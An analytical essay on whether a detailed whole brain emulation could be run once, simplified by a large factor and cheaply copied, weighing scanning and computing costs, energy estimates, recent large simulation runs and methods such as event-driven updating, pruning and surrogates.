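# Simulating a brain once, then simplifying and copying it, as a route to artificial minds

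## The argument and its premises

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of making an artificial mind by copying a biological one. Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out from the scan how its parts connect and behave, and run a computer model that behaves much as the original brain did. Nobody has done this for a human brain. One objection is that a model that closely followed every part might cost vastly more to run than a brain does, because a brain has an enormous number of small parts and a computer needs many operations to imitate each one.

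One reply is that the expensive version has to exist only once. Researchers could study this detailed simulation, the first model, to learn which of its details matter, and then derive a cheaper reduced model that does the same job. The reduction factor is the first model's running cost divided by the reduced model's. Software is easy to copy, so a single reduced model could become thousands. If the reduction factor is large enough, artificial minds are affordable even though the first model was extremely expensive. Each of the steps in this reply can fail independently.

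### What a brain simulation computes

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. It keeps a small voltage across its outer membrane. Proteins in the membrane called ion channels change this voltage by opening and closing to control the flow of charged atoms. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other cells. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels down a long fibre called the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that raises or lowers the next cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength.

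Those strengths change with use, and long-term memory depends on this plasticity. In their technical report *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) write that an emulation without plasticity would probably be a "severely confused mind", unable to form new lasting memories.

A simulation stores all this as numbers, such as a voltage for each cell and a strength for each synapse, along with rules that compute each number's next value from the current ones. Time advances in small steps, often a tenth of a millisecond to a millisecond. The computing demand is the number of things the model tracks, times the operations needed to update each one, times the updates per second. It is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is roughly a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers.

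Neuron models differ mainly in what they track. A point neuron model ignores the cell's shape. In its simplest form, it adds up incoming signals, lets the voltage leak back towards rest, and fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. A compartment model divides the cell into pieces short enough for the voltage in each to be nearly uniform. It treats each piece as a small electrical circuit, with the membrane as a capacitor and each type of ion channel as a variable resistor. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide to the number of compartments. With 10¹¹ neurons and about 10⁴ synapses on each, a human brain would need about 10¹⁵ compartments. More detailed models add the chemistry inside each piece.

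This route does not require a theory of how the brain thinks. An emulation, as Sandberg and Bostrom use the word, reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at some level of detail. Building one requires knowing the brain's parts, their connections and the local rules they follow. Intelligence is supposed to result from these, whether or not the builders can explain it.

### The 2008 ladder of detail

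At the workshop, John Fiala proposed eleven levels of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom adapted them and, for most levels, estimated the computing demand of running one human brain in real time. They call these 2008 estimates order-of-magnitude figures and "quite debatable".

| Level | What the model tracks | Demand (FLOP/s) | Factor over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3. Population model | average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | – |
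| 4. Spiking network | individual neurons, their spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | voltages, currents and ion channels in 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | also about 100 small molecules per compartment | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| 7. Proteome | also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 10 |
| 8. Protein complexes | also the states of assembled proteins | 10²⁷ | 10 |
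| 9. Distribution of complexes | also where in the cell they sit | 10³⁰ | 1,000 |
| 10. Single molecules | random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 10¹³ |

The fastest supercomputer in mid-2008 ran at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and cost about $100 million. According to the table, a spiking network would have needed a thousand such machines, and a compartment model would have needed ten million.

The last column lists the "large factors". If a spiking network could replace a brain model with full metabolism, the simulation would need ten million times less computing power. Even the single step from level 5 to level 4 would make a simulation affordable many years sooner. Sandberg and Bostrom extrapolated the price of supercomputers and expected a million dollars to buy enough power for level 4 in 2019 and for level 5 in 2033. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, the years were 2042 and 2068.

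However, recalculating the step from level 5 to level 4 from the table's own inputs gives a saving of about 100 times, not the 10,000 listed. The table's figure for the compartment model is ten times too high because it multiplies about 1,000 operations per millisecond by 10,000 time steps per second, although a second has only 1,000 milliseconds. Its figure for the spiking network is ten times too low, since 10¹⁵ connections with ten operations each and a thousand steps per second require 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, not the printed 10¹⁸. An appendix to the same report gives another figure for a compartment model of the same size, 1.2×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is roughly ten thousand times lower than the table's. This figure is also wrong. It multiplies 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,200 operations, but the Hodgkin–Huxley equations (the classic description of ion channels) take 1,200 operations per *millisecond*, so the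 result should be 1.2×10²¹ FLOP/s. The saving is therefore uncertain by two orders of magnitude even before any biology is considered.

In an informal poll at the workshop, participants mostly thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought that elements from levels 8 and 9 might be necessary "at least initially", but that most of a mature emulation could run at level 4 or 5 once people understood the basics. By the table's numbers, that implies a reduction factor somewhere between 10⁵ and 10¹². Their view matches the argument that a detailed emulation can later be simplified, but it is the opinion of two people at a small meeting (the report thanks thirteen participants by name). Fiala's view was less encouraging. He thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, but that level 6 or finer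 was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and protein changes contribute to the computation. If he is right, a reduced model cannot simply leave out the chemistry and must reproduce its effects with less computation.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Someone can make a detailed simulation of a human brain at least once.
2. Researchers can then cut its running cost by a large factor.
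3. The cut preserves the cognition that matters.
4. Copying the result costs little.
5. Therefore artificial minds are feasible, even if the first one is very expensive.

**Premise 1** depends on most of the assumptions that Sandberg and Bostrom list for emulation in general. Brain activity has to be computable, at least in every respect that affects behaviour. Scientists have to understand the components at the chosen level well enough to model them. There has to be scale separation at that level or above it, meaning that large-scale behaviour does not depend on smaller parts. Finally, it has to be possible to build a computer that can run the emulation. The argument is meant to weaken this last assumption, since it requires only one such computer, which may be slow.

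The first simulation has to run fast enough to serve as a standard of comparison. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a network of 10¹¹ simple neurons on 27 processors, and each simulated second took 50 days. The network did not emulate any particular brain, since he had nowhere to store the connections and regenerated them whenever the program needed them. At that speed, simulating a minute of brain activity takes about eight years. A detailed simulation that slow might count as existing, but nobody could watch it learn a skill, so nobody could check whether a reduced model learns the same way. If premise 1 fails outright, there is no simulation for premises 2 to 4 to apply to, though other routes to artificial minds are unaffected.

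**Premise 2** holds only if the detailed simulation contains more detail than it needs. If the builders happened to start at the coarsest level that works, there would be no surplus to remove, and they could only look for faster ways to compute exactly the same thing. The main reason to expect a surplus is that the first builders would not know what they could leave out, so they would include things to be safe. Sandberg and Bostrom write that early emulations may have to run at a finer level than later ones, because there may not yet be enough experience or enough test systems to tell which elements are strictly necessary.

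They also describe a way to find the right level of detail. Researchers would start with a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then simplify one ingredient at a time and see how far they can go before anything noticeable changes at the higher levels. The detailed simulation would then be the tool for making the simpler one. But much of this testing could happen on small pieces of brain, and the 2008 roadmap puts the search for the right level well before the first human emulation. If that search succeeds early, nobody needs to build the very expensive detailed simulation of a whole brain. The argument therefore covers the case where tests on small pieces do not settle the matter.

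There is a further difficulty with premise 2, which I take to be the more serious one.

Emulation is appealing partly because it requires so little understanding. But Sandberg and Bostrom also observe that the understanding a modeller needs rises steeply as a simulation gets coarser, while the computing power needed rises as it gets finer. Reduction makes the simulation coarser, so it saves computing power but requires knowledge that the first simulation did not. Perhaps automatic methods can supply some of that knowledge by fitting a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one. If nothing can, and premise 2 fails, the argument supports only a few minds that are extremely expensive to run, however easily their files can be copied.

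**Premise 3** keeps premise 2 from being trivial, because anyone can reduce the computation a model needs by any factor if they don't mind what is lost. Both premises must hold for the same reduction, and "the cognition that matters" must have a definite meaning, such as doing a job, keeping a particular person's memories, or being conscious. A reduced model might pass the first of these tests and fail the others. If premise 3 fails, the result is a program that needs little computation but is not the mind anyone wanted, and every copy would have the same fault.

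**Premise 4** looks the safest, since the model is a file and can be copied. Copying spreads the one-time cost of the scan, the first simulation and the search for a reduced model over all the copies. It doesn't lower the cost of running each copy, and a million copies running at once need a million times the hardware of one. So premise 4 cannot make up for a small reduction factor. If it failed, perhaps because the law forbade copying, each new mind would incur the full one-time cost.

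### Who has held which part

The argument has no standard text. Parts of it appear across four decades of writing about emulation, mostly as asides in works on other subjects.

The closest early statement is in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1986), which imagines a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with software, one clump of about a hundred neurons at a time. Occasionally the surgeon merges several simulated clumps into one "equivalent but more efficient program". The finished mind can then be copied into other machines. Moravec later generalizes the idea. Mathematicians can sometimes turn a long computation into a short one with the same answer, as the young Gauss did when he added the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that they form fifty pairs that each sum to 101. Moravec argues that applying such transformations to a program that simulates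 a person leaves the person intact, because mathematical equivalence is what matters, not the details of the process.

That covers premises 2, 3 and 4 in a few paragraphs, but premise 3 follows trivially, because an exact transformation preserves everything by definition. Gauss's shortcut works because those hundred numbers follow a regular pattern, and Moravec does not show that a simulated brain has one, or say how much computation it would save. He also allows the program to skip operations that "don't matter in the long run". This differs from an exact transformation because someone has to establish which operations those are, and dropping the wrong ones changes the person.

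Two later pieces by the same author bear indirectly on the argument. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1998) holds that one could interrupt a simulation and translate it into very different data structures on a very different computer, and its inhabitants would carry on without noticing. This supports the idea that a mind does not depend on one particular encoding, but it gives no reason to think that an encoding requiring little computation exists. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computation required, putting the whole brain at about 100 million MIPS of "efficient computation", or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The estimate starts from the retina, which makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina's work comes to 1,000 million instructions per second.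 Moravec multiplies this by 100,000 because the brain is about that much larger. The result is some eight orders of magnitude below the 2008 table's figure for a compartment model, but it applies to programs that engineers write from scratch to do the brain's job. It suggests that this job may take far less computation than a detailed simulation uses, but it does not show how to simplify the simulation into such a program.

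The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, as Sandberg and Bostrom report it, also starts from a simple unit, so it involves no reduction. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, for a total of 2×10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Unlike the others, Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* gives a biological reason to expect premise 2 to be true. Neurons and synapses are noisy and unreliable, so the brain probably has a lot of redundancy at the smallest scale to compensate. More reliable hardware would not need this redundancy and should therefore be substantially more efficient. The reasoning is plausible, but it does not quantify the gain or identify which parts are redundant.

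The economist Robin Hanson gives the clearest account of copying. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposes that scientists learn to model small brain units "good enough" for the whole to behave like the original, even if it does not reproduce every detail. He compares this to porting software to a new machine, which one can do without understanding the program. If the first upload is very expensive to make but cheap to copy, he concludes, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job. Selling many copies could likewise recover a large initial cost of training. This account includes premises 1 and 4 and the economics that join them. It lacks premise 2, since the models are adequate and affordable from the start, and substantial changes to the structure of a mind, such as splitting off "partials", come only at the end of the period Hanson describes.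 His warning about models that are not quite good enough bears on premise 3. If they get something like the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong, they would probably go mad or attempt suicide.

Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em*, keeps to this plan. Its scheme is to train one emulation, or "em", for a job and copy it a million times. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, this requires cheap fast computers, cheap fast scanners and good models of brain cells. Hanson waits for computers to become fast and cheap enough to run the model, whereas the argument from reduction would simplify the model until available computers could run it.

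Sandberg and Bostrom come closest to linking the resource-intensive first emulation to a later one that needs fewer resources. They do so in a couple of sentences, then explain that their main concern is when and how emulation will first be achieved, "rather than its eventual mature or 'best' form".

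## What the first simulation would cost

Engineers could create a first mind by scanning an existing brain and simulating it, or by growing a new one inside a computer, either through artificial evolution or by simulating a brain's development from infancy. Scanning a brain is expensive even before the simulation starts. Growing a mind avoids the scan but requires far more simulated time.

### Scanning a brain

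The scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announces one for a male fruit fly. It covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. A human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many. The largest piece of human brain mapped in this much detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues. People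 have fully proofread 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that piece.

The cost of mapping a connectome has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome in 1986 to about $100 in recent work on small animals, but for rodents the proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron. In the essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, calculates that a billion-dollar budget would require a cost of $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Automation is the main hope for reaching those prices. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected the proofreading of a mouse brain to cost $7–21 billion, and a tracing program that Google released in 2025 cuts that human labour about 80-fold.

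If software does nearly all the proofreading, Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost a few hundred million dollars. The first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage, and later ones tens of billions each. The estimates for complete emulations, including recordings and modelling, are about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s. Schons says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates ten years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for the human. All of these estimates also depend on someone first succeeding with a brain of under a million neurons. The first human connectome alone would cost more than the estimate for a complete human emulation, which includes a connectome, so the emulation estimate must depend on scanning getting cheaper.

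A map of dead tissue shows which neurons connect, but researchers also need recordings from living neurons to set the numbers in the model, such as how quickly a cell recovers after firing. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any adult animal, and the best attempt recorded about half of the neurons in a worm. Schons therefore expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people and to resemble no particular person. This is a drawback for the copying argument, because a generic brain has no profession and someone would have to teach it one before the copies were worth much.

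### Running the scanned brain

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the requirements of two reference scenarios. Their "simplified lower-bound" scenario uses the simplest point neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. Their "illustrative moderately complex" scenario uses neurons with five compartments and Hodgkin–Huxley ion channels, and synapses that weaken or strengthen for a few seconds with use.

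Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. The whole brain would need around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes. A single current chip is fast enough, but it would take several to hold the data.

Scaling the same figures to the 86 billion neurons of a human brain gives roughly 3×10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. This is crude because it ignores differences in the number of synapses per neuron. Schons's own estimate for memory is similar, at one to three petabytes, but the estimate for speed is at least thirty times higher, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and runs at 1.74×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so it could hold either version but on paper is fast enough only for the lower speed estimate. Machines of that class typically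 cost about $600 million, so for a model this simple the computer would be much cheaper than the scan.

Those figures are lower bounds, however. Both scenarios omit glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. They also omit long-term plasticity, so neither model could form a new memory. Schons says any viable emulation must have plasticity, modulatory systems and some non-neuronal cells, and by that standard neither scenario describes an emulation. A very detailed model might also need hundreds of compartments per neuron instead of five. The figures also exclude fitting the model to data, which is part of the one-time cost but which Zanichelli and colleagues think is too variable to estimate.

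### The largest runs so far

| Run | Neurons | Neuron model | Hardware | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Brain Project, rodent cortex (reported 2023) | 10 million | biologically detailed | 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s supercomputer | about 30,000 times slower than real time |
| Fudan University, human scale (2024) | 86 billion | simplified | 14,012 GPUs | 120 times slower |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | about 9 million | hundreds of compartments each | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 32 times slower |
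| CerebroSim, human scale (2026) | 86 billion | point neurons | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | not reported |

The two human-scale runs have the right number of neurons, but they are not simulations of anyone's brain. The Fudan team extrapolated its model's wiring from an MRI scan of a team member, which was far too coarse to show single cells. The model gave each neuron about 600 synapses, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few. The run covered about five minutes of brain time, which takes ten hours at that speed.

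In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a brain simulation with 100 trillion synapses, a realistic number, on a Chinese supercomputer. They used brain scans to set how densely each small region connects to the others, but the individual connections are random. The program can therefore regenerate the same synapses from a seed whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them, much as Izhikevich's program did in 2005. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline. But regeneration works only if the connections are random and never change. A scanned brain has particular connections, and a brain that learns keeps changing them, so an emulation would have to store them all.

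The mouse-cortex run is closer to what the argument means by a detailed simulation. Researchers at the University of Electro-Communications led it with the Allen Institute in Seattle, and the model has 26 billion synapses and 86 connected brain regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). According to the Allen Institute, the model tracks ion flow and voltage in many separate compartments of each neuron. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire (2025) that it is not uncommon for simulations this detailed to run thousands of times slower than real time. The model lacks plasticity and neuromodulators, and its sensory input is not very detailed. Arkhipov thinks a whole macaque brain of six billion neurons would fit on the same machine, but warns that running a brain model does not make it "complete or accurate".

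If compute scales with neuron count alone, simulating a human brain at this level of detail would take about 9,600 Fugakus to run at the same speed as the mouse simulation, or about 300,000 to run in real time. The mouse simulation sustained an estimated 7.3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a real-time human simulation would need about 2×10²¹ FLOP/s. That is close to the 1.2×10²¹ FLOP/s that the 2008 appendix should have given for a compartment model. The match is partly coincidence, because the 2008 model had about 10,000 compartments per neuron and the mouse model has hundreds.

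Processors running these programs spend most of their time waiting for data from memory or from other processors, rather than doing arithmetic. The mouse run used under 2% of Fugaku's peak speed, and CerebroSim used about 1% of the peak of the nodes it ran on. The waiting is getting worse. El Capitan is about 42,400 times faster than Japan's Earth Simulator, a leading machine in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory.

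### The energy objection

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that current chips could never power a mind at or above the human level. They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, and reason as follows:

1. Simulating one second of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts for about 8 hours, which is 7.8×10⁹ joules.
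2. A mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, so it would need 2.7 megawatts.
3. A human brain has a thousand times as many again. It would need 2.7 gigawatts, still for 8 hours, or 7.8×10¹³ joules per second of thought.
4. A human brain runs on 12 watts. Comparing this with 2.7 gigawatts, they conclude that the brain is 9×10⁸ times more efficient.
5. The simulation also runs 30,000 times too slowly. Multiplying by that gives their final factor of 2.7×10¹³.

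Step 4 contains an arithmetic error, since 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25×10⁸. For one second of thought, the simulation uses 7.8×10¹³ joules and the brain uses 12, so the final factor should be about 6.5×10¹², roughly a quarter of the published figure.

Even after the correction, a detailed simulation of one human brain in real time would still draw 78 terawatts, about 65 times the generating capacity of the United States. Stiefel and Coggan multiply the power needed for one brain by three to account for superiority over humans, and then by eight billion to account for all of humanity. They also regard the Blue Brain figure as an underestimate, because the model leaves out plasticity, glia and much of the chemistry inside cells.

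The factor depends heavily on the software and the machine, though. Fugaku draws about 30 megawatts and took 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity in nearly as many neurons as in the Blue Brain example. That is about 10⁹ joules, an eighth of the earlier figure, and gives a factor of about 8×10¹¹ when scaled to a human brain. The two models differ in detail, so the difference between the figures isn't purely a measure of progress.

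The larger problem is that Stiefel and Coggan treat the number as the energy needed to run any artificial mind, because they hold that equal intelligence requires equal computation. They allow that a model without precise biological detail might reduce the figure by a factor of 1,000, which they consider far too little. Anyone who accepts their claim about computation has already rejected premise 2, so the energy calculation adds little. Otherwise, the 6.5×10¹² figure applies only to the first simulation.

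The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a similar claim, which Anders Sandberg quotes and answers in *Energetics of the brain and AI*. Krauss says a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, while a brain uses about 10 watts. Closing that 10¹²-fold gap would take 40 doublings in energy efficiency, or 120 years at three years per doubling. Sandberg replies that efficiency has been doubling every 1.57 years, which would shorten the 120 years to about 63. He also calculates that 10 terawatts could power 4×10²⁰ operations per second at 25 billionths of a joule each, a rough average for computers at the time, or 10²² with graphics chips. Both figures are above most estimates of the brain's computation. The median of the estimates collected by the research project AI Impacts was 10¹⁸.

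Sandberg objects that assuming an operation count and then deriving energy use from it "will give you any answer you want". This is a fair criticism of Krauss's figure as a minimum for all thinking machines, but the figure is not a bad estimate for a real-time compartment model. Such a model needs roughly 10²¹ FLOP/s, which falls between Sandberg's two numbers.

### Growing a mind instead

Evolving an artificial mind is attractive because nobody has to understand or scan a brain. Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, estimates the energy this would take with the formula E = gpe, where g is the number of generations, p is the population size and e is the energy needed to simulate and test one creature.

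Winfield's estimate of e, the energy needed per creature, starts from a simulated robot with about as many neurons as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302. Simulating the robot uses about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times what a real animal of that size uses. Simulating a human brain's synapses would raise this by a factor of 10¹⁰ to 10¹², and more complex creatures need longer tests, so Winfield estimates about 10¹⁷ joules per creature. At the higher factor, that is enough for about 15 months of simulated life. Winfield then multiplies by a million to cover the population, the generations, other species that must evolve alongside, and failed attempts. The total is 10²³ joules, nearly 200 years of humanity's energy use at the 2010 rate.

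Winfield rightly calls the factor of a million very optimistic. A thousand generations of a thousand creatures would use it up, leaving nothing for failed attempts. We can't infer from Earth's history how many failures to expect because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012, any species that asks the question lives on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, however rare such planets are.

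In this route, simplification has to come first because the energy needed to simulate one creature is multiplied by a million. People would evolve the simplest models that might work, rather than evolve detailed simulations and simplify the winner afterwards. If e were a thousand times smaller, the total would fall to about ten weeks of the world's energy use.

Simulating development requires only one brain, but it has to run through a whole childhood. At the speed of the mouse-cortex run, a twenty-year upbringing would take 640 years. At the Blue Brain Project's rate of energy use, it would take about 5×10²² joules, half of Winfield's total for all of evolution. The two totals are this close more because of the brain model's detail than because of the length of the upbringing, since Winfield's creatures take far less energy to run. The model would also need rules for growth and learning,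 which none of the record-size runs has.

### When the one-time cost is too high

A high one-time cost is not by itself an objection to this approach, because it can be spread over many copies. Suppose the scan, the first simulation and the search for a reduced model cost $100 billion altogether. Each copy's share would be $100,000 if there were a million copies and $1,000 if there were a hundred million. Once the reduced model works, nobody has to run the detailed simulation again, so even a factor of 6.5×10¹² need not raise the cost of running a copy.

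Somebody has to pay for the first simulation before there are any copies to share the cost. Whether anyone can afford it depends mostly on how fast it has to run. The table below gives rough figures for simulating a human brain at compartment-model detail. The figures are scaled by neuron count from the Blue Brain and Fugaku runs and assume machines like El Capitan at $600 million each.

| Speed | Machines | Price of hardware | Time to simulate 30 seconds | Time to simulate a month |
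| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30,000 times slower (Blue Brain) | 8 | $5 billion | 10 days | 2,400 years |
| 32 times slower (Fugaku) | 2,400 | $1.5 trillion | 16 minutes | 2.6 years |
| Real time | 78,000 | $47 trillion | 30 seconds | 1 month |

Thirty seconds is a realistic length for one kind of test. The ZAPBench benchmark scores models of the larval zebrafish brain on how well they predict 30 seconds of activity across more than 70,000 neurons. Simulating 30 seconds of human brain activity would use about $65 million of electricity, at the Blue Brain Project's rate of energy use and ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A government or a large company could afford that, along with the slowest set of machines.

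To test learning, researchers might have to run the original simulation for a month of brain time. At the same energy cost, the electricity alone would come to about $5.6 trillion. Finishing within a 40-year career would take another $100 billion to $300 billion of hardware, depending on which of the two runs one scales up. Researchers would probably need several such runs, because a first attempt at simulating a brain is unlikely to work. The argument fails if nobody can build the machine. It also fails at today's prices if the first simulation has to learn at this level of detail before anyone can simplify it.

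Simplifying pieces of brain first is cheaper. The electricity to simulate one second of the Blue Brain Project's 10-million-neuron circuit costs about $220, and a month would cost about $560 million. Fugaku could simulate a month of mouse cortex in under three years. The risk of starting with pieces is that an error too small to notice in one could matter when thousands are connected.

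## Ways to make a simulation cheaper, and how far the savings combine

Premise 2 holds only if the running cost falls by a large amount. Some methods run the same model with less computation or on better machines. These exact savings can't harm the simulated mind, because the neurons behave as they did before. All other methods change the model by storing its numbers less precisely, dropping variables, deleting connections, or replacing parts with something trained to imitate them. These approximations can save more, but each one requires evidence that the mind survives it.

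### Exact savings

Most brain simulators are clock-driven, meaning they recompute every neuron and synapse at every time step, usually every tenth of a millisecond, although most synapses are idle in most steps. Sandberg notes in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that the brain's energy use limits neurons to an average of at most 3.1 spikes per second. A typical synapse therefore receives a spike in fewer than one step in 3,000.

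Event-driven updating skips the time steps in which a synapse receives no spike. When a neuron fires, the program finds its outgoing synapses and checks how long ago it last updated them. Between spikes, the variables of a simple synapse model return to rest exponentially. A variable that starts a distance d from rest is at distance d·e^(−t/τ) after time t, where τ sets the speed of recovery, so one calculation replaces thousands of small steps. The program then adds the effect of the new spike and passes it to the receiving neuron. The method needs no new data and changes the results only by tiny rounding differences.

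The more complex human model in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues makes a good test case. It has five-compartment neurons and synapses that tire and recover with use. In real time it would need:

- **Neurons:** 3.45 million FLOP/s each, times 86 billion, or 3.0×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- **Synapses:** 8 operations per step, times 10,000 steps per second, times 170 trillion, or 1.36×10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

The total is 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. Zanichelli and colleagues also put human scale at about 10¹⁹ in their summary. The previous section's figure of 3×10¹⁷ came from scaling up the compute needed per neuron and evidently left out the synapses.

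An event-driven update takes about 100 operations, mostly to compute the exponentials. At one spike per second, each synapse then needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, an 800-fold saving. All the synapses together need 1.7×10¹⁶ FLOP/s. But the neurons still need 3.0×10¹⁷, because the variables in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations change continuously and no formula gives their later values directly. The total is 3.2×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a 44-fold saving. At three spikes per second, the saving would be 40-fold.

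With these inputs, computation can fall by a factor of at most 47 if the neurons stay clock-driven, because the neurons' share would remain even if the synapses needed no computation. Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that computation falls by "several orders of magnitude" in this case, which these inputs rule out, though they warn that the gains shrink in dense networks with high firing rates. A firing neuron's roughly 2,000 synapses are also scattered through memory, and graphics chips read scattered data slowly.

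Besides doing arithmetic, a simulation must hold the state of every synapse in fast memory, at about 16 bytes each, and move that data to and from the processors. The table shows how many Nvidia H100 chips each requirement would take on its own.

| Requirement | Clock-driven | Chips | Event-driven | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 210,000 | 3.2×10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 4,700 |
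| Memory traffic | 2.7×10¹⁹ bytes/s | 9 million | 1.1×10¹⁶ bytes/s | 12,000–36,000 |
| Memory capacity | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |

The event-driven traffic figure assumes that scattered reads reach 10–30% of a chip's top speed. The capacity figure is within Zanichelli and colleagues' range of one to three petabytes.

The largest requirement determines how many chips the simulation needs. Event-driven updating cuts that number from millions (a worst case, since chips can reuse some data without fetching it again) to about 34,000. Memory is then the largest requirement, so cutting the arithmetic tenfold would not reduce the number of chips. Schons reaches a similar number with a different method, estimating about 20,000 graphics chips for a human model with the simplest neurons.

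Better hardware also gives an exact saving, provided it runs the same equations. Sandberg expects special-purpose chips to save one or two orders of magnitude over general-purpose ones. Ordinary progress helps less. At the growth rates that Zanichelli and colleagues report, arithmetic becomes about 240 times faster in a decade, but memory access becomes only 10 times faster and the links between chips only 5 times faster.

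Neuromorphic chips, which copy some of the brain's organisation, reduce data movement by keeping memory beside the processors and computing only when spikes arrive. Intel's Hala Point system holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain would need 75 such systems for its neurons, but about 1,300 for its synapses. Moving to such hardware can also mean simplifying the model, because Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are poorly suited to event-driven computation.

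### Approximations

**Lower precision** is the mildest change. Simulators commonly store a variable in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. Switching to 16 bits keeps about three and requires no new data, only runs of the original simulation for comparison. Arithmetic can run twice as fast, and the memory for each synapse shrinks from 16 bytes to about 10. The memory saving is less than half because the part that records which neurons the synapse joins has to keep its full length.

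Rounding mainly affects slow changes. In the usual 16-bit format, adding 0.0004 to a strength of 1 gives exactly 1, so a synapse that learns in steps that small never learns. Engineers can keep the learning variables at full precision, but this takes perhaps another 16 bytes. A synapse with long-term plasticity would then need 26 bytes, compared with 16 before any memory reduction.

**Fewer state variables** make each cell's equations simpler. The Hodgkin–Huxley model has at least four variables per compartment, Izhikevich's model has two for the whole neuron, and the simplest point neuron has one. To fit a simpler model to a detailed neuron, researchers inject many different currents into the detailed neuron and record its voltage and spikes. An optimisation program then adjusts the simpler model until its spikes match, and the researchers test the result on currents not used in the fitting.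 The detailed simulation can supply as much of this data as they have the computing time for.

The simpler neuron has no separate ion channels, so it can't predict what happens when a drug blocks one. A good fit also doesn't guarantee correct behaviour in new conditions, because quite different parameter settings can produce nearly the same output. Sandberg cites 1,200 operations per millisecond for the Hodgkin–Huxley model and 13 for Izhikevich's, a reduction of about 90 times. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that Izhikevich's model can need hundreds or thousands of operations for accurate results, which would eliminate most or all of that reduction.

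**Pruning** deletes connections. Researchers rank the synapses by strength, or by how much the network's activity changes without them, then remove the lowest-ranked and adjust the rest to compensate. This requires the strength of every synapse and recordings of the full network's activity. Pruning is valuable because it directly reduces the memory needed. In the test case, removing half the synapses would cut the number of chips from 34,000 to 17,000, and removing 90% would cut it to 3,400, at which point arithmetic would again become the limit. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after cuts this deep. Pruning may also remove weak synapses that learning would later have strengthened.

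A **surrogate** is a neural network trained to replace one part of the simulation, such as a neuron or a small circuit. Researchers run the detailed part on a wide range of inputs, train the network to predict its outputs, and test the network on new inputs. They then put the network into the larger simulation, where its outputs affect other cells, whose responses feed back into it. Small errors can therefore build up and push the network into conditions its training didn't cover.

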